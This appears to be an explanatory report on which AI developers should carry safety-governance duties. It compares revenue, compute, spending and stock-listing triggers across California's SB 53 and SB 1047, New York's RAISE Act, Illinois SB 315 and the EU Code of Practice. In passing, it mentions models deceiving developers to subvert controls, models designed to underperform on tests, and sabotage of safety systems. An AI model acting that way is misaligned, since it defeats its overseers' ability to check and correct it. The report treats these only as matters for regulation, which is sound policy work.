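# Deciding which AI developers carry safety-governance duties: company size, social impact or stock-market listing

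## What the duties are and who might carry them

A safety-governance duty is an obligation on how an organisation oversees safety. It may require the board to form a risk committee, management to publish its safety rules, or the company to report accidents to the authorities. California and the European Union now place such duties on companies that develop advanced AI models. Anyone who writes such a law or code has to decide first which organisations it will bind. This is difficult because the companies that build these models have little in common as companies. For example, one belongs to a rocket manufacturer, and another grew out of a hedge fund.

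Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have closely competing models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi describes Anthropic struggling against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 and regaining the lead after it released Opus 5.5. But of the two, only Anthropic has listed shares, which have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026.

In California the two companies owe the same safety-governance duties. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) puts its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer". AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, has the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A large frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million of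 revenue in the previous calendar year, whether or not it is listed on a stock market. Both companies almost certainly qualify, so each must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and give its safety staff a way to report concerns anonymously.

A stock-market listing adds duties of a different kind. Listed companies must file public quarterly and annual financial reports, according to Texas Public Radio's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026), and OpenAI does not yet have to. Nasdaq also has rules about who may sit on board committees. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is exempt from some of these rules as a "controlled company", because a trust elects most of its directors, and it has used the exemption to put its own president on the committee that nominates directors.

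Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) mentions that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the mechanisms for overseeing it. Such a warning does not by itself oblige anyone to reduce the risk. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but OpenAI's board already had one in 2025, when no listing was imminent. Anthropic's listing therefore changed what investors learn about it but did not change either company's duties under the California Act.

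### Trigger, threshold and proxy

A trigger is the fact about an organisation, model or product that brings a duty into force. A threshold is the value at which a measured trigger takes effect. SB 53 has two triggers for its heaviest duties: annual revenue, with a threshold of $500 million, and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model), with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Some triggers, such as whether a company has listed shares, are yes-or-no facts and need no threshold.

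A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what lawmakers care about but cannot measure directly. California's legislators were unusually open about theirs. The Act directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so that "frontier developer" continues to mean developers at the frontier and "large frontier developer" continues to mean "well-resourced" ones. Compute stands in for being at the frontier, and revenue for having money to spend on compliance. Proxies can be inaccurate. For example, a start-up with several billion dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell is well resourced but has no revenue.

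### The seven main duties

SB 53 and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a longer Code of Practice, show what these duties look like in practice. The Chapter sets out one way to meet the EU AI Act's obligations for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. The Code is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, explains that a provider may show by other means that it complies with the Act, and that the Commission could begin enforcement on 2 August 2026. In late 2025 the institute also compared eight developers' published policies with the Code. Some of those policies have changed since, but the comparison still shows how unevenly developers had taken up these duties voluntarily.

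A board risk committee is a group of directors who oversee how management handles dangerous capabilities. Under the Code, this can be a committee of the board in its supervisory role or another suitably independent body. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has real formal power, since it "may reverse a decision" under a provision quoted by the Future of Life Institute. The institute found no oversight body in xAI's framework of August 2025. A start-up whose board consists of two founders and an investor has nobody to form a committee from, so it would have to recruit outside directors who understand the subject. The time this takes is probably a bigger burden than the expense.

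The responsible senior officer is a single named executive who answers for safety. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who must see that the company's policy on catastrophic risk works in practice, and signatories of the Code give at least one member of their management the task of supporting and monitoring the risk work. In a small firm, the role takes up part of an existing executive's week. It is difficult to make the officer independent, since in a company of twenty people that person is quite likely to also badly want the model to ship.

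Internal auditors check whether safeguards designed by others are adequate, and report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they are checking. Few small firms have such a function. The European Commission's chapter therefore lets a signatory that is a small or medium-sized enterprise, or a "small mid-cap" (the next size up), have its board review the risk processes periodically instead, for instance by approving management's own assessment of the framework. This spares these firms a standing audit department, but it also removes the independent check that is internal audit's main purpose.

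A published safety framework states how a developer will recognise a dangerous model and what it will do about one. SB 53 lists ten matters that a large frontier developer's framework must address, including the capability thresholds that count as dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also comply with the framework, so breaking a promise made in it is a breach of the law.

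Writing the document might take a small firm a few weeks of technical staff time, and running the tests it commits the firm to would take much more. California does not require this of frontier developers below the revenue line. They must publish only a short transparency report with each new model, including its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A developer that already publishes a model card (the customary fact sheet for a new model) can put all of this information there.

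Incident reporting alerts the authorities to accidents early. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition covers death or injury resulting from the theft of model weights or from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes catastrophe materially more likely.

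The European reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. Signatories must report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. This duty costs a small firm almost nothing until an incident occurs, apart from the monitoring needed to detect one. In California, the Act's civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law without risking that fine.

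A whistleblower channel lets employees report danger without losing their jobs. SB 53 forbids all frontier developers to retaliate against employees who work on critical safety risks and who report, with reasonable cause, a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the Act. Frontier developers must also tell those employees about their rights, which they can do with an office notice or an annual letter. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors every quarter. Anonymity is hard to provide in a very small firm, because if only three people work on safety, their colleagues can probably guess who complained.

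Outside audit, in which an independent organisation examines the developer's safety work, is the least settled of the seven duties. Signatories of the Code have internal audit plus "external assurance as appropriate", which leaves them a good deal of discretion. California requires no audit, but a large developer must describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic promised an outside review of its procedures about once a year and OpenAI had outside auditors for its security controls, while Meta's and xAI's frameworks did not mention audit at all. This duty is probably the heaviest of the seven for a small firm, because the auditor's fee will not shrink in proportion to the client's size and someone on the technical staff has to spend weeks explaining the systems.

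### Who owns the main developers

A listed company has shares that trade on a stock exchange. A privately funded developer has no listed shares and gets its money from its founders, venture funds, strategic investors or private lenders. The ten developers most often mentioned in arguments about safety governance had the following status in December 2026.

| Developer | Ownership | Shares on an exchange |
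|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent public benefit corporation | Yes, Nasdaq, since 19 November 2026 |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | SpaceX's, since June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet | Alphabet's |
| Meta's AI unit | Part of Meta | Meta's |
| Zhipu (also Z.ai) | Independent | Yes, Hong Kong |
| MiniMax | Independent | Yes, Hong Kong |
| OpenAI | Privately funded | No; management expects a listing in 2027 |
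| Safe Superintelligence | Privately funded | No |
| Mistral | Privately funded | No |
| DeepSeek | Privately funded | No |

Anthropic, the most recent AI developer to go public, sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, which The Tech Portal reported as the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance investors' interests against a wider public good. Investors could already buy into Google DeepMind through Alphabet and xAI through SpaceX, so Khaleej Times's description of Anthropic as the world's first publicly traded frontier AI company is true only in a narrow sense.

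SpaceX acquired xAI earlier in 2026 and then raised $75 billion in its own offering in June. Elon Musk kept more than 80% of the votes, according to Texas Public Radio's description of the prospectus. The listed company is thus a rocket company that owns an AI developer. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit also belong to larger listed companies. In all three cases, the board that answers to shareholders oversees a group that mostly does things other than train frontier models.

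OpenAI's expected listing date has shifted. On 8 June 2026 the company announced that it had confidentially submitted a registration statement, the document that begins a US listing (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*). That month, the press expected an offering before the end of the year. By August the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, was telling staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Until it lists, OpenAI is a very large, privately funded developer.

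The other developers that are private, as far as is publicly known, are Safe Superintelligence, the start-up Ilya Sutskever co-founded after he left OpenAI; Mistral, a French company; and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer backed by a hedge fund. Private companies publish little about their ownership, so anyone who plans to build a rule around these three should first check that they are still private.

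### Four candidate triggers

Rule-makers have four main criteria for deciding which developers carry a duty. A company-size criterion applies the duty once the developer's revenue, staff or assets pass a set figure. A social-reach criterion applies it once enough people or businesses use the developer's systems, directly or through other companies' products. A scale-of-impact criterion depends on how much harm the developer's activities could cause, even if hardly anyone uses its products. A stock-market listing criterion applies the duty when the company's shares start trading, often through a "comply or explain" code. Under such a code, the company must either follow each provision or state publicly why it does not.

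## How to judge a trigger, and whether to measure the model or the company

A law requiring a risk committee at every company with more than 1,000 employees would be easy to apply, but it would cover supermarket chains and miss most AI start-ups. If the law instead covered any company whose AI "could cause a catastrophe", it would target the right companies, but nobody could say in advance which ones those were. Real proposals fall between these extremes, and a fixed set of tests makes them easier to compare.

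### Seven tests for a trigger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written after Governor Gavin Newsom asked for expert advice on governing AI, sets out several of these tests. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses other tests to assess training compute, the trigger lawmakers have chosen most often.

| Test | Question to answer |
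|---|---|
| Fit | Does the trigger pick out the organisations or models that gave lawmakers their reason for the duty? |
| Over-inclusion and under-inclusion | How many organisations does it bind that do not pose the risk, and how many does it miss that do? |
| Ease of measurement | Can the developer work out the figure cheaply, and can an outsider check it? |
| Timing | Does the duty begin before harm is possible, and early enough for the developer to prepare? |
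| Resistance to avoidance | Can a developer escape the duty without becoming less dangerous? |
| Cost to small entrants | Does the duty fall on firms that cannot afford it? |
| Updating | How soon will the trigger go out of date, and who can change it? |

Fit matters most, because a trigger that measures the wrong thing is useless even if it does well on the other tests. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers start from their purpose. Lawmakers who want to spare start-ups can exempt firms below a certain headcount or revenue, while those who fear that criminals will misuse a model should look at how well it performs the dangerous task. So no single trigger is likely to suit every duty.

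The timing test is hard to pass because a developer gets some of the relevant information late. It can estimate compute before training, but it has test results only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. A rule on handling training data therefore cannot depend on user numbers, because the developer would already have used the data by the time it learned that the rule applied.

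Outside checking matters because companies may otherwise decide for themselves that a law does not apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule that left this decision to the companies, and say that doing so can defeat a law's purpose.

The tests also conflict. Heim and Koessler point out that the measures that track risk most closely tend to be the hardest to take. They suggest attaching light, provisional duties, such as notifying a regulator, to crude measures and keeping burdensome duties for precise ones. They would also set higher thresholds for stricter duties. Whether a trigger is good enough therefore depends on the duty attached to it.

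### What a threshold can measure

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds into four kinds according to what they measure, and show that other fields of law already use each kind.

Developer-level thresholds measure the company. For example, US workplace-safety rules exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping some injury logs. Cost-level thresholds measure what goes into a product. They include training compute, which is a large part of a model's cost. The nearest precedent in the California report is the Clean Air Act, which requires permits for plants that could emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the industry. Model-level thresholds measure the product's properties, as when regulators test children's toys for lead. Impact-level thresholds measure the effects of the product's use, such as how many businesses rely on it.

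The report advises against "generic" developer-level thresholds, meaning customary measures, such as headcount, that ignore what is particular about AI. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential and possibly risky model, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were fairly small by headcount when the report came out in June 2025. A headcount rule would also catch large companies in other industries that are only trying AI out. These objections do not obviously apply to a company-level measure designed for the AI industry, such as annual spending on AI research.

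The report advises lawmakers not to use training compute, a cost-level threshold, on its own. It suggests that compute may work best as a first filter, picking out developers for closer scrutiny with little effort. It considers model-level and impact-level thresholds promising for safety and corporate governance but not quite ready, because experts do not yet agree on which risk tests to trust, and a developer that lets anyone download its model may not know who uses it. The report recommends that lawmakers be able to change both the number that triggers the duties and the measure itself, whichever measure they choose.

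### Training compute as a trigger

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. Companies developing a model above it had to notify the government, report how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model do harmful things). President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, but the threshold remained in California's bills.

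The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, a tenth as high. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this line poses systemic risk. Its provider must tell the European Commission within two weeks, and must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

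Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so reaching 10^26 would take roughly 10,000 such chips running for a year. They estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024 and 10^25 cost about $7 million, using optimistic assumptions about rental prices and excluding staff and experiments.

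The tenfold gap reflected a difference in policy. In 2024 the European threshold covered models at the frontier, while the American one was meant for the next generation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 operations at the end of 2024 and that no known model exceeded 10^26.

Compute is related to risk through three correlations. A model trained with more compute usually makes fewer prediction errors, a model with fewer errors is usually more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. All three correlations are loose, and the last is probably the loosest, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

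Supporters of a training-compute threshold defend it on practical grounds. A developer has to budget for compute anyway, so it knows the approximate figure before training starts. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. A developer that avoids the rule by cutting compute, and changes nothing else, gets a weaker and therefore less dangerous model. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and most start-ups.

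Compute's greatest weakness as a trigger is that the threshold goes out of date. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, cites researchers' estimate that these improvements are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover models of a given capability, but that would bind more and more small developers, particularly as chips also become cheaper. Heim and Koessler accept that this is an argument for raising the threshold as well as for lowering it. Lawmakers have to decide whether the threshold should track a fixed level of capability or a short list of leading developers, because one number cannot do both over time.

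Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would get further scrutiny, and its test results would determine which safeguards it needed. A developer might have to take precautions in the meantime, but it could drop them if the model proved harmless.

### SB 1047 and its veto

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, used both compute and cost as its trigger. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The legislature added the cost test to address critics' complaint that, as compute became cheaper, the bill would bind companies far from the frontier.

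The cost test would have been the stricter of the two conditions from the start, because $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's prices. They also report that the number of operations per dollar from AI chips had been doubling about every two years, so the amount of computing needed to meet the cost test would have kept rising without any amendment to the law.

The $100 million cost threshold reduces over-inclusion but makes under-inclusion worse, since a model of a given capability becomes cheaper to train each year and would eventually fall below the threshold. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027, but Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, notes that the agency could not have changed the cost threshold, which rose with inflation. Lowering the compute threshold would therefore not have brought in any model below the cost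 threshold.

The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He added that any framework had to rest on evidence and keep pace with the technology.

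The objection about small models is fair, because a compute threshold can miss some that should be covered. Executive Order 14110 had partly addressed this with a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether that works, because data quality matters more for some biological models and many more laboratories can afford to train them.

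The point about settings is weaker because it concerns a different kind of harm. SB 1047 dealt with mass casualties and damage above $500 million. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if no hospital or bank uses it. The setting matters much more for harms such as unfair hiring decisions. For those harms, Heim and Koessler also want rules on how people use AI.

A year later California enacted SB 53, which kept the 10^26 compute threshold and replaced the training-cost test with a revenue test for the heaviest duties. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, and the attorney general could have sought damages if a breach led to such harm. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish, report and follow their own frameworks. Compute is an equally crude proxy for risk in both bills, but it is easier to defend in SB 53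 because mistakes about whom the law covers have less serious consequences.

### The case for covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that lawmakers should regulate the companies that build the most advanced models instead of trying to define which models are dangerous. Under entity-based regulation, a characteristic of the organisation, such as how much it spends on AI research, triggers the rules, which can then cover everything it does that might be dangerous.

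In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which spends extra computing time reasoning before it answers. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047's compute threshold would almost certainly have missed o1-mini. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. The abilities of such models depend partly on inference compute, the operations a model uses to answer a question, which a training threshold does not count.

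A law that uses a compute threshold also has to define what counts as training. When lawmakers first adopted these thresholds, about 99% of a model's training budget went into pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. By 2025, industry observers put the share of later stages at 10 to 20% and expected it to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a law would have to settle whether to count the operations used to generate artificial training data, runs that crash and restart from a saved copy, and learning that continues after release. It would also have to settle whether, if a covered model helps to invent a more efficient design, a new model built on that design is covered too.

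Existing rules and proposals differ on which computation counts towards a model's training total. The EU AI Act includes generating artificial data and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of data). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The same model could therefore be covered by the law in one place but not in another, and a developer just above the threshold would have good reason to dispute the count.

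The details of how training compute is measured matter more for models close to the threshold. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that these details were not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold each year. A model trained with ten times the threshold is covered however the compute is counted. Leaving out inference compute is a more serious problem, since more accurate counting of training compute would still not have covered o1-mini.

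Ball and Ramakrishnan then consider whether a law could use dangerous properties themselves as the trigger, such as a strong tendency to deceive. Researchers disagree about how to measure these properties, and they may emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. Such a trigger would also discourage developers from looking for them, because finding one would bring the developer under the law. The public currently relies on developers to do much of this searching.

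A rule that deals with each AI model separately will probably miss dangers that come from a company's conduct or from how models are used. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent such theft or sabotage. When a company runs a model internally, for example to trade on financial markets, the danger depends partly on the staff and other systems involved. Two models can also be dangerous in combination, such as a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it.

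Ball and Ramakrishnan's main precedent is financial regulation. They think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug company, since it has to keep watching its systems for new attacks after release. Regulators can approve each drug because its development takes years and changes little from year to year. A bank's products change all the time, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

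One objection is that a company could stay below a threshold by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that US law can already treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that such a trick would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. In that case they would still want special rules for the leaders, but they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Their proposal would then be under-inclusive in the way Newsom complained about, which weakens it as much as it weakened SB 1047.

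### The defence of compute, and the dispute in 2026

A month after the veto, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued for a two-stage system. Regulators would require dangerous-capability tests for every model above a compute threshold, and restrict only the models that did badly. The article accepts that compute is a crude proxy, but argues that without some first filter, every new model would need tests that many start-ups could not afford. User numbers would be available too late to serve as that filter.

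For o1, the article suggests counting the compute used for later training or even for answering questions. Another option is to cover any model that performs about as well as one above the compute threshold. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a May 2024 draft of SB 1047 did this by including models that could reasonably be expected to match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Transformer concedes that this is "a bit of a fudge", since the developer has to judge performance before it can know whether the law applies. But it addresses the main weakness of a compute threshold, which is that models can become more capable without their training compute crossing it.

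This is a good reply to people who would test every model directly, but a weaker one to Ball and Ramakrishnan, whose spending trigger would also spare small firms. The compute and spending triggers select many of the same companies because large training runs are expensive. But a compute threshold might miss a rich developer that builds its products from many small models, and a spending threshold might miss a firm that trains one very large model on a modest budget.

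Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that while progress came mainly from larger pre-training runs, regulators could tell which companies were near the frontier by tracking chips and energy use, and could roughly predict how capable the next model would be. Caputo suspected in early 2025 that this period was ending. Compute would then be less informative, more companies might reach the frontier by different routes, and regulators could no longer rely on a general sense of which ones mattered. This would also make entity-based regulation harder, because it assumes that the important developers are few and easy to recognise.

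Legislators have mostly kept compute as the trigger. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes the position in 2026. New York's RAISE Act at first included a $100 million compute-cost test and covered distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed both and adopted California's language. Illinois's SB 315 and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also follow California.

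Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the 10^26 threshold. Grok 3 became the first model to cross it in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. This growth is a problem for duties that apply to each model. It matters less for the heaviest duties in SB 53 because they apply to companies, which can each release many models and must also pass the revenue test.

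Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and revise it regularly. This would fit the purpose of the laws much better than compute does, but developers would not know whether they were covered until they had a model to test, and they could avoid coverage more easily. Heim and Koessler warn that companies can choose favourable tests or design a model to underperform on them. The EU's arrangement is a reasonable compromise. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds a threshold. The Commission can amend the threshold itself, whereas SB 53 provides only for a yearly reassessment.

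### Duties on models and duties on organisations

Separating the duties resolves part of the disagreement. A duty to test a model for its ability to help with cyberattacks applies to a particular model at a particular time. A duty to have a board risk committee applies to the organisation and continues between releases, because a company cannot sensibly have a committee for one model and none for the next.

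Lawmakers who impose a testing duty must specify which models to test. Specifying the company is not enough, because a large developer may release many minor models that don't need close examination. Compute works tolerably well as a criterion, particularly if the law also covers small models that perform like large ones. But a duty tied to each new model also requires a definition of "new". Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software, and demanding a full report after every adjustment would be absurd. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company should instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it has found, and report separately before a decision that could greatly increase the risk.

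The trigger for a risk committee has different requirements. It should depend on something that changes slowly, so that the duty does not come and go with each model. Companies should be able to predict when they will meet it, because recruiting suitable directors takes time. Cost to small entrants also matters more, because a firm that trains one model a year pays for only one round of tests but needs a full committee, just as a firm that trains ten does.

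A law that places duties on companies can still use training compute as evidence of which companies to cover. It could apply to any developer that has ever trained a model above 10^26 operations, and then regulate how that developer is run. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of design a sensible intermediate step, and SB 53 already does something similar for large frontier developers. The design would still miss a company whose most dangerous system consisted of many small models working together.

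Most safety-governance duties fall on the organisation, including the requirements for a responsible officer, an internal auditor and a whistleblower channel. Their trigger should therefore depend mainly on facts about the organisation, preferably about its AI work, because Bommasani and colleagues warn against general measures of size.

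## Company size as the trigger

California, New York and Illinois all use company size to decide which AI developers carry the heaviest safety-governance duties. They measure size by annual revenue and set the threshold at $500 million. A threshold based on staff numbers, spending, assets or market value would cover a somewhat different set of developers.

### What each measure shows about a developer

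A company's revenue indicates whether it can pay for compliance out of its sales. Companies already calculate revenue for tax purposes and accountants check it, so it is easy to prove. But a laboratory may spend heavily for years before it sells anything, and its revenue during that time does not reflect what it is building. Revenue may also have little to do with AI, as at Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. A developer that sells through a cloud company may record either the customer's whole payment or only its own share as revenue, so two developers with identical sales can report different totals.

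Of all the measures of company size, spending on AI research and development is the closest to the activity that worries lawmakers, because it reflects what a company is trying to build, whether or not anybody buys it. But it is difficult to decide which projects count, particularly in a large company with many research teams. Spending on compute alone is narrower and easier to check, because developers that rent chips receive bills for them. If a developer buys chips for its own data centres, a law would have to divide their price between the several years they are used.

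Headcount is easy to measure, but DeepSeek has shown that it is a poor guide to a developer's models. Headcount does indicate whether a company has enough people to carry out a particular duty. For example, a firm of 20 people cannot staff an internal audit department, however much it earns.

Bank regulators usually measure size by total assets, which makes sense because a bank's assets are mostly loans, and bad loans can ruin it. An AI developer's most dangerous assets are its models, which hardly appear in its accounts. US accounting rules require companies to treat most research costs as expenses in the year they occur, so a model that cost $1 billion to develop may add very little to the balance sheet. The balance sheet does include cash from investors and any chips and buildings the company owns. An asset test would therefore catch a well-funded start-up that has nothing to sell, while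 a revenue test would miss it.

A test based on valuation would catch the same start-up. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at about $32 billion in April 2025, before it had released a product. But valuations depend on investors' mood, so a market crash could end a developer's duties even though its models were just as dangerous. A private company also gets a new valuation only when it raises money or sells shares, and it chooses when to do that.

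### The two tiers in SB 53

SB 53 identifies large frontier developers through a chain of definitions, starting with "foundation model", a model trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many different tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences would probably fall outside this definition, however much computing it used.

In California, a foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes. This settles one of the disputes there about how to measure training compute.

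A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained such a model or begun to train one. In AGORA's text, it is enough that the person "intends to use" the necessary computing power. A developer therefore comes under the Act when it starts a large enough training run, even if the run later fails. The definition does not mention revenue. As worded, it still covers a company that has trained one frontier model, even if the company builds only small models afterwards.

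The last test is the previous year's revenue, including that of affiliates. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, anyone the developer controls, or anyone under the same control, whether directly or through other companies. A laboratory inside a large group therefore counts as large from its first day as a frontier developer, and dividing a business among subsidiaries does not reduce the revenue counted. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor has control. The Act does not define "control" or "gross revenues", and it does not require the revenue to come from AI.

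A developer can also lose its large status. If its revenue fell from $600 million one year to $450 million the next, it would lose that status the following January, even if it was still selling the same models.

Developers in both tiers must publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. They may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and add summaries of its risk assessments to each transparency report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

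The Act does not require either tier to have a board risk committee, a responsible officer or an internal auditor. A large developer's framework must describe how internal governance ensures the framework is carried out, but the developer chooses the arrangements.

The Act's civil penalties do not apply to the lower tier, so whistleblower protection is the main duty with real enforcement there. Employees of any frontier developer can sue over retaliation, and the court can order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. If an employee shows that their whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

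The legislature wrote in its findings that it aimed to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

### From no revenue test to $500 million

The revenue test was a late addition to SB 53. Two 2025 analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, both titled *SB 53 (Wiener)*, show how it developed. In the version of 8 July, a "large developer" was anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue. For its hearing on 16 July, the committee proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The same amendments introduced annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the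 new profession of AI auditor time to grow.

By 5 September the bill's threshold was $500 million and it no longer required audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in its second analysis that these changes, among others, were meant to address opponents' concerns. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. The attorney general lost the power to change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, and the Department of Technology now only makes recommendations to the legislature. Two technology industry groups still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

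The September version was stricter for some companies and more lenient for others. The committee's July amendments would have made revenue part of the bill's only definition of a covered developer, so a company below $100 million would apparently have owed nothing. The September version gave those companies the lower tier's lighter duties. A start-up with a frontier model and $50 million of revenue would have owed every duty under the 8 July version, none under the committee's amendments, and a few under the final Act. Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million gained most from the September changes, because they moved from the full set of duties to the lighter one. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September.

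### New York and Illinois

New York adopted the same revenue test by amending its RAISE Act. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the amendment replaced a test based on computing with California's revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one.

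Illinois followed when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force; the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
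|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier developer | Trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million, with affiliates, in the preceding calendar year | Same | Same |
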